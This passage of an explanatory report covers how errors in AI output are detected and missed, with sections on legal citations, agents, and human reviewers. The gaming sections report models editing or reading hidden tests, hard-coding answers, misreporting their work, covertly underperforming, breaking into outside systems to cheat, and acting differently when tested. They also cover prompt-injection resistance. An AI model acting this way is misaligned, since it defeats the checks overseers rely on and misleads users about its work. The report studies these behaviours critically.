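Developers also publish their own figures, which can change after publication. Fortune (2026) found in archived copies that OpenAI's launch-day announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and about three hours later gave 2%. The figure for the previous model was also revised, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance.

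### Warning signals

A reader who wants to check only the doubtful answers needs something measurable that changes when a model is guessing.

The most direct candidate for a warning sign of an error is the probability that the model gives to each token, the word or fragment of a word that it produces next. If it gives the date 3 July a probability of 4%, the date is probably a guess. But these probabilities depend on wording as well as fact. A model may put nearly all its probability on one date but split it between "3 July" and "July 3rd", so that each wording gets a lower probability than the date itself. Later training can also distort the probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which show that its probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

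A user can also ask the model how confident it is. The reply is also generated text, but it can still carry information. Good calibration alone doesn't make it useful. A model that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80% confident" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but those ratings don't help a reader decide which answers to check.

Asking the same question several times gives a different kind of evidence. When the model has learned a fact, its answers tend to agree, and when it is guessing they tend to scatter, as they did for Kalai's birthday. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a refined version in *Nature* called semantic entropy. Their method samples several answers, uses a language model to group those that mean the same thing, and computes

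entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of samples in each group. Ten answers that all mean 3 July form one group, and the entropy is zero however varied the wording. Eight answers for one date and two for another give 0.72. Kalai's three different dates give 1.58, the most that three samples can produce. In Farquhar's tests, if one picked a right answer and a wrong one at random, the wrong one had the higher entropy about 79% of the time. Tossing a coin would manage 50%.

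Those models date from 2023 and early 2024. For current models, the closest evidence is how often they decline to answer when they don't know the answer. Fable 5.2 declined or gave a partial answer on about 43% of the questions it failed to get right. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the figure is about 96%, the best on the Artificial Analysis test. A high figure doesn't prove good judgement, because a model can reach it by declining nearly every question. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, comes third. To measure how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones, we also need to know how many right answers it withheld. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that no warning was available, since a model may be unsure and answer anyway.

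A more basic weakness of agreement between samples is that a model can make the same mistake every time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 each time, but the right answer is 1. Models process text as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters, so asking again doesn't remove the cause. Asking again also doesn't help when the error comes from a common misconception in the training text or an outdated web page that the model finds on each search.

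Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes asking Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a tiny function from C into Python. The function adds one to a number. All three models gave the same translation, and none mentioned that the C and Python versions can behave differently once the number gets too large for C to store. Anyone who took their agreement as confirmation would have missed the difference.

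Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that repeated samples disagree on 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. A reviewer who checks only those 150 answers does 15% of the work and can find 60% of the errors. The other 850 answers still contain 40 errors, or 4.7%. This trade-off is worthwhile for many purposes, but nobody checks the remaining 40 errors, and they look more trustworthy because the model repeated them.

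### Errors over long tasks

An agent that takes 100 steps has 100 chances to go wrong, compared with one for a model answering a single question. If each step is right 99% of the time, the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the result, the agent succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To succeed 90% of the time, it would need about 99.9% accuracy at each step.

Real agents can do much better than this because they can notice and repair mistakes. If an agent fixes 80% of its mistakes before they do harm, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2% and the success rate rises to 82%. This works well in software, where a crash or a failed test shows the agent that something is wrong. Mistakes also tend to cluster. If an agent always gets every step right in half of its tasks and gets each step right 98% of the time in the other half, the average is still 99%, but 57% of tasks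 succeed. But an early misunderstanding can spoil every later step that builds on it.

An agent can fix only the errors it detects, and it may mistake the wrong signal for success. The engineer who wrote the Trail of Bits article maintains Vendetect, a program that finds copied code. When it crashed for one user, Claude diagnosed a fault in a complicated function and submitted a long, confident fix. The engineer had written that function months earlier and found the diagnosis plausible. The fix stopped the crash, but the program then produced no output and failed its tests.

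The function had been correct. Two of the user's files had names that differed only in capitalization, and a Mac normally treats such names as identical. Running the tests exposed the bad fix, but finding the real cause took a person who knew the program and could reproduce the crash.

### Invented legal citations

Legal briefs make many separate claims, and a single error can have serious consequences. If a brief cites 30 cases and each citation is independently right 98% of the time, there is a 45% chance that at least one is wrong.

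The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had invented, according to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the two New York lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000, largely for standing by the fake decisions after they had been challenged.

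It is quick to check whether a cited case exists. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free service that looks up a citation and shows whether the case is in its collection. Developers can use the same collection to check every citation in a brief against more than 18 million citations on file. Hicks, who works for the non-profit that runs the service, makes clear that it can't tell whether a real case supports the claim it is cited for. Someone has to read the case to find that out.

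Such a citation will pass a database search. It may also pass a quick skim, because the case may concern a related area of law, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns. The reader has to open the decision, understand it, judge whether it still has authority and compare it with the sentence in the brief. In terms of the worked example, the check takes perhaps half an hour instead of seconds, and a hurried reader may still miss the error.

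*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford and Yale study of commercial legal research tools, counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. For example, an answer that correctly says the American constitution protects same-sex marriage counts as a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The tools search a legal database and give the results to a language model. Their makers had advertised them as avoiding hallucinations, and one promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which could be accurate if it meant only that the links led to real documents. When the researchers asked that company's tool about notable opinions by a judge who never existed, it cited a real opinion by someone else.

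On more than 200 questions in spring 2024, the three tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The best, Lexis+ AI, gave accurate and properly supported answers to 65% of questions, and Westlaw's tool to 42%. The third, Ask Practical Law AI, refused or gave no source for more than 60% of questions, and its hallucination rate rises to over two fifths when those are excluded. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quotes the 17% to 33% range in the present tense, but the range comes from tests of products that are now more than two years old.

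Newer errors often involve real cases. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief to a federal appeals court. The brief cited one real decision as reversing a penalty against a lawyer, when that decision had upheld it. The lawyer blamed summaries on public websites, so the judges checked those sites' summaries of the cited cases and found none of the false quotations. They fined the lawyer $2,500, which probably doesn't cover the time they and their staff spent checking.

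Even a lawyer who knows about the errors may fix only the obvious ones. In a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants complained about invented quotations, and the other side filed a corrected brief the next day. The new brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026).

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October.

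In February, Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse. Charlotin's quarterly numbers have since fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

He may be right about invented cases, which software can now catch before anyone files them. But his database includes only cases in which a court noticed the false material and mentioned it, and courts are more likely to notice a citation to a case that doesn't exist than a false description of a real one. If errors are shifting from invented cases to false descriptions, his count will fall faster than the number of errors.

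## Gaming: outputs that pass a check without being correct

If a lawyer keeps regenerating a brief until every citation passes a database search, the final brief will cite no invented cases, but it may still misdescribe real ones. Keeping only the outputs that pass a check removes the errors the check can detect and leaves the others, even when nobody is trying to game the check.

Gaming, or passing a check without doing what the check is for, differs from accidental error in where the mistakes fall. Suppose a reviewer checks the same nine of the ten figures in every brief. If mistakes fall at random, the reviewer can expect to catch about 90% of them each month. But if a developer adjusts the model after each review so that fewer briefs fail, the model could end up getting those nine figures right and the tenth wrong. The same review would then catch none of the remaining mistakes, and the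 model would seem to have improved because fewer briefs were rejected.

A verifier's record of catching accidental errors is therefore a poor guide to how well it will catch gaming. The commenter on Wentworth's essay worried about a deceitful person producing work that only seems fine, but the developer in this example isn't trying to deceive anyone.

A model could neglect the tenth figure without intending to game the check, and a reader who relies on that figure would be no better off than if it had. Intent matters more for predicting what the same model will do on other tasks and whether telling it to stop is likely to work.

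### Retrying until something passes

The simplest way to produce gamed outputs is to try repeatedly. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability *p*, every correct attempt passes the check, and a share *f* of wrong attempts passes too. If someone retries until an attempt passes, the accepted output is correct with probability

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)f)

For a check that passes only 5% of wrong attempts, this gives:

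| Chance that an attempt is right | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that the accepted output is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 95% |
| 20% | 4.2 | 83% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 69% |
| 1% | 16.8 | 17% |

The check passes a twentieth of wrong attempts in every row. On the hardest task, most accepted outputs are wrong because wrong attempts outnumber right ones by 99 to 1, so the wrong attempts that pass still outnumber the right ones by about five to one. For 95% of accepted outputs to be right on that task, the check could pass only about one wrong attempt in 1,900.

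In an earlier example, a model that was right one time in ten took 21 minutes on average to produce an answer that passed a six-second check, and the check never made mistakes. In the third row, the check instead passes 5% of wrong attempts. The average time falls to about 14 minutes, which would look like an improvement to someone who measured only speed, but 31% of the accepted answers are wrong.

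The formula treats all wrong attempts as equally likely to pass. A real check may reject nearly every kind of wrong attempt but always accept one particular kind. Retrying then gives the model more chances to produce that kind.

Cheating can account for a large share of passes on tests of hacking ability. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of tasks honestly, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. In the formula's terms, about a fifth of the attempts that didn't honestly solve a task passed anyway.

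Many of those submitted answers were presumably right, since the models had copied them. Whether copying matters depends on what the output is for. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an audit by the coding company Cursor, which judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful fixes on a software benchmark came from retrieving a known solution. A user with one of those bugs might be glad of the known fix, but a company that chose the model for its score would be disappointed by its work on a bug that nobody had fixed before.

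### Training on a flawed grader

Unlike retrying, reinforcement learning changes the model, making rewarded attempts more likely. If the grader rewards some wrong attempts, training makes those more likely too, which researchers call reward hacking.

This kind of training raises *f* in the formula. Suppose a model gets 20% of tasks right, and training raises the share of wrong attempts that pass from 5% to 50%. The pass rate rises from 24% to 60%, but the share of passing outputs that are correct falls from 83% to 33%. On tasks the model never solves, only gamed attempts earn a reward, so training can reinforce only those.

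Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training tasks that placed the model in front of a login screen without giving it a password. The grader favoured attempts that got past the screen anyway. Anthropic then tested its models on other computer tasks that had not shown this flaw during training. Every released Claude model tried to guess or find credentials in every run, and in about 20% of runs Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways around the barrier.

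This is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because it included no comparison with a model that had never seen the faulty tasks. Any persistent agent might try an obvious password. In an experiment that Rogero describes, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tested the effect of training more directly by creating conflicts between what people wanted and what the grader rewarded. OpenAI's o3 model tended to do what the grader rewarded, and this tendency grew stronger as training went on.

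A model can keep such habits even when nobody is rewarding it. If it has learned to game tests in training, it may also game its users' tests, even though users don't adjust the model when its code passes.

### How often models game coding tests

Most of the experiments concern software, because automated tests usually do the grading there and researchers can inspect what the model did. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) drew wide attention to the problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had asked o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. o3's program returned the answer that the scoring software had already worked out, instead of doing the calculation itself.

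o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. METR suggested that the difference might arise because o3 could read the full scoring code in the second set, or because those tasks were harder. On one task o3 did it in every run.

METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, o3 planned to game the scoring in 80% of runs, whether or not METR added "Please do not cheat" to the prompt. With 20 runs for each prompt, METR could have missed a modest effect, but not a large one. METR knew of only one case in which a person had gamed its tasks in this way, even though people were paid more for higher scores.

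METR had to find such cases by reading runs that looked suspicious, so it may have missed some. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that no model can pass honestly, so *p* is zero and every pass is gamed. The researchers took existing coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might specify a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. They told the models to follow the instructions over the tests and to report any contradiction.

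On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed the tests 76% of the time when one test expected a wrong result and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems where one test expected a wrong result, it passed only 2.9% of the time. Some models edited the tests after being told not to. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that behaved differently when tested.

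Real tests seldom contradict the instructions so directly, and these models are now old. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested newer models on 89 ordinary tasks. For each task, they left a folder containing the solution and the hidden tests, and recorded whether the model opened those files.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended shortcuts | Told not to open solutions or tests |
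|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% |

The first column probably overstates the problem. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests, and offered to redo the work without them. A user can easily reject a shortcut that the model discloses.

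The middle column is closer to ordinary use, because people can ask a model not to cheat but can't list loopholes they don't know about. A general request roughly halved the rate for four of the five models. A specific ban lowered it much more but didn't eliminate cheating. In one run where Roth and colleagues told GLM-5.2 not to read the folder's contents, its written reasoning was that it could still run the files.

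These rates don't carry over from one test to another, so a single "cheating rate" for a model has little meaning apart from the test that produced it. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on *ImpossibleBench*, where the models gamed 78% to 100% of tasks, and on a third test, where they gamed at most 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but gamed *ImpossibleBench* least often.

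The results agree better on difficulty. Roth and colleagues found more gaming on tasks that took longer to solve. Gui (*Coding or Cheating?*, 2026) found that nearly every coding model tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out. These attempts were rare on easy problems and common on the hardest. This makes the selection problem worse, because harder tasks lower *p* and also raise *f* if more attempts at gaming lead to more successes.

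### Larger programs

The size of a task may matter too. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests for each feature, but not a second set of tests that used the same features in combination, as real users would.

Nearly every agent passed almost all of the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were much lower. With Claude Code, for example, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its attempts. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the size of the program, though size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none reached zero. Giving agents more rounds to improve their programs didn't reliably close the gap, and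 sometimes widened it.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent produced a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests. But an agent whose features work separately and fail together may have made a mistake that the visible tests didn't cover. The gap is therefore better read as an upper limit on gaming. A developer who sees only the visible tests can't tell gaming from a mistake, and the program is broken in either case.

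### Errors that persuade the person checking

Human verifiers can also approve wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that training models on human ratings, a standard way of making assistants more helpful, made their wrong answers more convincing to the people rating them. Raters reward answers that seem right to them, so a model can raise its score by becoming more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

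For comparison, the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers and for programs that passed all their tests. Accuracy rose, but the raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, this training did not reward good explanations, and unconvinced raters chose "unsure". Raters therefore failed to recognise some correct answers, whereas training on approval had led them to accept more wrong ones.

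More recent evidence is mostly about what agents tell users about their own work. Anthropic screened training episodes for final reports that clearly contradicted what the model had done. On tasks common to several models, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The screen caught only blatant cases. Rogero also cites a study by the research lab Transluce, which found agents in real coding sessions overstating their success or weakening the processes that check them. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

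Subtle cases can fool even a person who is looking for them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) checked runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2's account of its solutions was so plausible that peralice first suspected a bug in the grader. In fact, the code used slightly different numbers from the ones the model had reported, and the difference mattered. The study was quick and tentative, but it shows the danger of relying on a model's explanation instead of reading its code.

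In the same month, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had underperformed without disclosing it and that monitors had mostly missed it.

Outsiders can also cause wrong outputs by planting text in a web page, email or document that an agent will read. The agent may treat the text as an instruction and do something its user never asked for. Models have become much better at resisting this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of simulated attacks the company's model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had the remaining 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts worked would be about 65%.

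### Can developers fix it?

A more optimistic view is that gaming comes from flaws in particular graders, and that developers can fix each one. Several results support this. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's gaming rate from 92% to 1% on one set of impossible tasks by telling it to stop and report faulty tests. On another set, letting it hand a task to a person cut the rate from 54% to 9%, though the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

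Other attempts to fix the problem with instructions have been less successful. Kouremetis reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% with explicit rules and threats of failure, but eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating. The warnings made four models cheat more, and some of the remaining cheating moved to methods less obvious than a web search.

Newer models also tend to game less on the tests that developers use. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results for its Mythos Preview model, gives a gaming rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, down from 45.0% for Opus 4.6. The rate fell to 20.0% when the model was instructed not to cheat. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of training episodes on a large group of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts to cheat were far more common,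 and on the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, the screen flagged attempts in at least 20% of episodes for every model. The low rate of rewarded cheating therefore depends heavily on graders that don't reward the attempts.

According to Rogero, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests. In response, OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

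*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports an independent December test in which the security firm Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios several times each. The rate of gaming was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Such a large difference between current models suggests that training capable agents does not inevitably lead to gaming.

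But gaming is also measured by a check, and models may behave differently when they recognise it. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on the benchmark that peralice uses, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Opus 5.5. On one task where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut the rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 also recognises some tests without being told, its measured rate may understate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

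Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 with a tool that examines the model's internal workings. In 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, the tool found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about whether this makes the model behave better or worse. OpenAI cautions in its system card that not observing failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

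METR warned in 2025 that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it gaming a check, they also reward gaming that the monitor misses. It preferred using the monitor to find flaws in the grader and then fixing them. That avoids teaching the model to hide its gaming, but someone still has to find each flaw. Anthropic writes that reducing reward hacking in training gets harder as models advance.

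After discovering the login problem in its computer tasks, Anthropic audited all its training tasks of that type and judged that around half rewarded hacking or left an opening for it. It withdrew those tasks from future training until it could improve them. Testers had examined the tasks before training, but some of that testing used older models that couldn't find the openings. Anthropic has since found that weaker models can find more of them when given more computing time and better instructions. A company that relies on an automatic check in its product has the same problem, because upgrading the model may increase the share of wrong outputs that pass, even if the check stays the same.

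## How well people catch errors

The analyst in the worked example missed one error in four. In experiments, people who check AI output, even experts, often miss more than half of the errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted mistakes in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to review them. The experts flagged 44% of the planted mistakes and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings.

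### How checking differs from doing

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, gives several reasons why checking AI output is hard in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article carried by the Kansas Press Association. One is that checking has no obvious stopping point. Someone writing a brief generally knows when it is finished, or at least good enough, but someone checking it doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error would be or what it would look like.

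A checker also knows the material less well than a writer does. Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies, which found that people remember what they produced far better than what they only read. An analyst who writes a brief has looked up every figure and might notice later if one changed. When the same analyst checks a model's draft, they are seeing the figures for the first time. The draft also reads smoothly, and other research Feigh cites found that text seems more credible when it is easy to read.

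Missing material is especially hard to notice. *For the record* (2026), a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, points out that finding an omission means recognising what is absent. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 51% of the AI's false positives (things it reported that weren't there) but only 40% of its false negatives (things it missed).

### Whether people choose to check

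Overreliance means accepting a wrong output that one could have rejected. Many researchers attribute it to automation bias, a tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people also choose whether to check by weighing the effort against what they expect to gain. The formula in the worked example is based on a similar comparison.

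The researchers tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 80%, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in a pilot. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw a highlighted path to it, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

Without the highlighted path, people accepted more wrong exits on harder mazes. The path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but on the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced overreliance. This fits the theory, because following the path takes about as much effort as solving a small maze but much less than solving a large one.

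Later experiments varied the effort needed to follow the explanation. Written directions such as "left, up, right, up" are harder to check than a line on the maze, and people overrelied on the AI more often when the explanation took more effort to use. Raising the payment for a correct answer reduced overreliance.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to review figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of carbon dioxide emissions in company reports. Some participants had the extra work of supplying the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one, and they accepted more wrong suggestions than the others.

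But a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect in that experiment. The best predictor of performance was the participant's attitude to AI, measured in a survey at least a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, so they weren't just rejecting everything.

The results of Shaw and Nave's *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* are harder to explain with the cost-benefit theory. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions that people often answer quickly and wrongly. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, though it takes only a few seconds to check that the total would then be $1.20.

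In one experiment, participants could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it gave the right answer or a confident wrong one. Compared with people working alone, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that participants accepted the chatbot's wrong answers 80% of the time and were more confident than people without AI.

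Even though people accepted most wrong answers, consulting the chatbot would raise their expected score as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time, assuming the two effects stayed the same whatever its accuracy. It is more troubling that people skipped a check that would have taken almost no effort. The cost-benefit theory can account for this if people believed the chatbot was reliable and so saw little to gain from checking. In that case, making the check easier won't help much unless people also have a realistic idea of the error rate.

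The Next Web article describes a later study in which the model was usually wrong on the questions. Payment raised the accuracy of people using the model from 9% to 16%, but people without AI scored 27%.

### Explanations that a user can check

The highlighted path in the maze experiment is an unusually good explanation because it lets a person verify the answer without solving the maze. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they allow this kind of verification. It compares the path to the extra evidence that makes some mathematical problems easy to check, such as the two primes that multiply to give a large number.

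Most explanations in the studies Fok and Weld reviewed don't help people check the answer. For example, a program that judges whether a film review is positive might highlight the word "brilliant" to show what influenced its judgment. A reader may find that reassuring, but the reviewer could have written that a brilliant cast was wasted, and the only way to find out is to read the review. Fok and Weld cite user studies in which such highlights helped no more than showing the program's confidence.

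A highlighted passage can help a reader check the answer to a factual question if it comes from a trusted source and contains the evidence the reader needs. If someone asks when a treaty took effect and the program highlights the sentence that gives the date, the reader can confirm the answer immediately.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In all five where it did, people using the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. Three of the other 24 showed the same benefit, but in those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but five successes is a small number, and Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations were verifiable.

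Even a checkable explanation may reveal that an answer is wrong without revealing the right one. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, people can tell that the route is wrong but not which exit is right. The maze experiment was also designed so that every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong path. But a language model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. In *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, a model generated plausible copies of court decisions it had invented.

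In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic explanations on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI advice. The other groups received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

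| Advice | Accuracy of GPT-4 (first choice) | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for that, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Some of their advantage may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning.

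The researchers tried to separate the two effects. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was right. The advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but this restriction excluded the cases in which the format had changed the answer.

The result for lists is clearer and more worrying. When the first choice on GPT-4's list was wrong, radiologists still followed it most of the time. The list resembled careful practice, since doctors commonly work through several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. The formats failed on somewhat different cases, so the exact rates are hard to compare, but the gap is large.

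### Doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three doctors who didn't know which group a participant belonged to then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

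The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because three of the six recommendations were sound for everyone. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the planted errors reduced scores on the other three by about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so scores probably fell further among those who read the flawed advice.

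The trial shows that advice can mislead trained doctors even when they are free to ignore it. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether the training helped. It also doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better with no AI. The scores measure the quality of the diagnosis, not the share of planted errors that the doctors noticed.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

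### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Wrong advice was common in all these experiments. Half of the recommendations were wrong for the doctors in Pakistan who received flawed advice, and the advice was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms. Good products make far fewer mistakes. Feigh compares checking their output to airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they easily conclude that the threats aren't there.

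The *EduPanel* results help to show why. Suppose that reviewers always catch 44% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of correct outputs, whatever the error rate. For 1,000 outputs, this gives:

| Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 110 | 75 | 59% |
| 50 | 22 | 95 | 19% |
| 10 | 4.4 | 99 | 4% |

The first row is close to the experiment, in which about a quarter of the ratings contained planted errors. In the last row, more than 95% of the reviewers' suspicions are false alarms, and each takes time to investigate. Reviewers will probably start to ignore weak suspicions, including some that are correct, and so catch fewer than 44% of errors. Experiments with many planted errors may therefore overstate how well people check a reliable product. They may also understate it, because participants have less reason to be careful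 when their mistakes can't harm a patient.

Feigh adds that people may gradually become less vigilant when automation usually performs well, because checking then feels unproductive.

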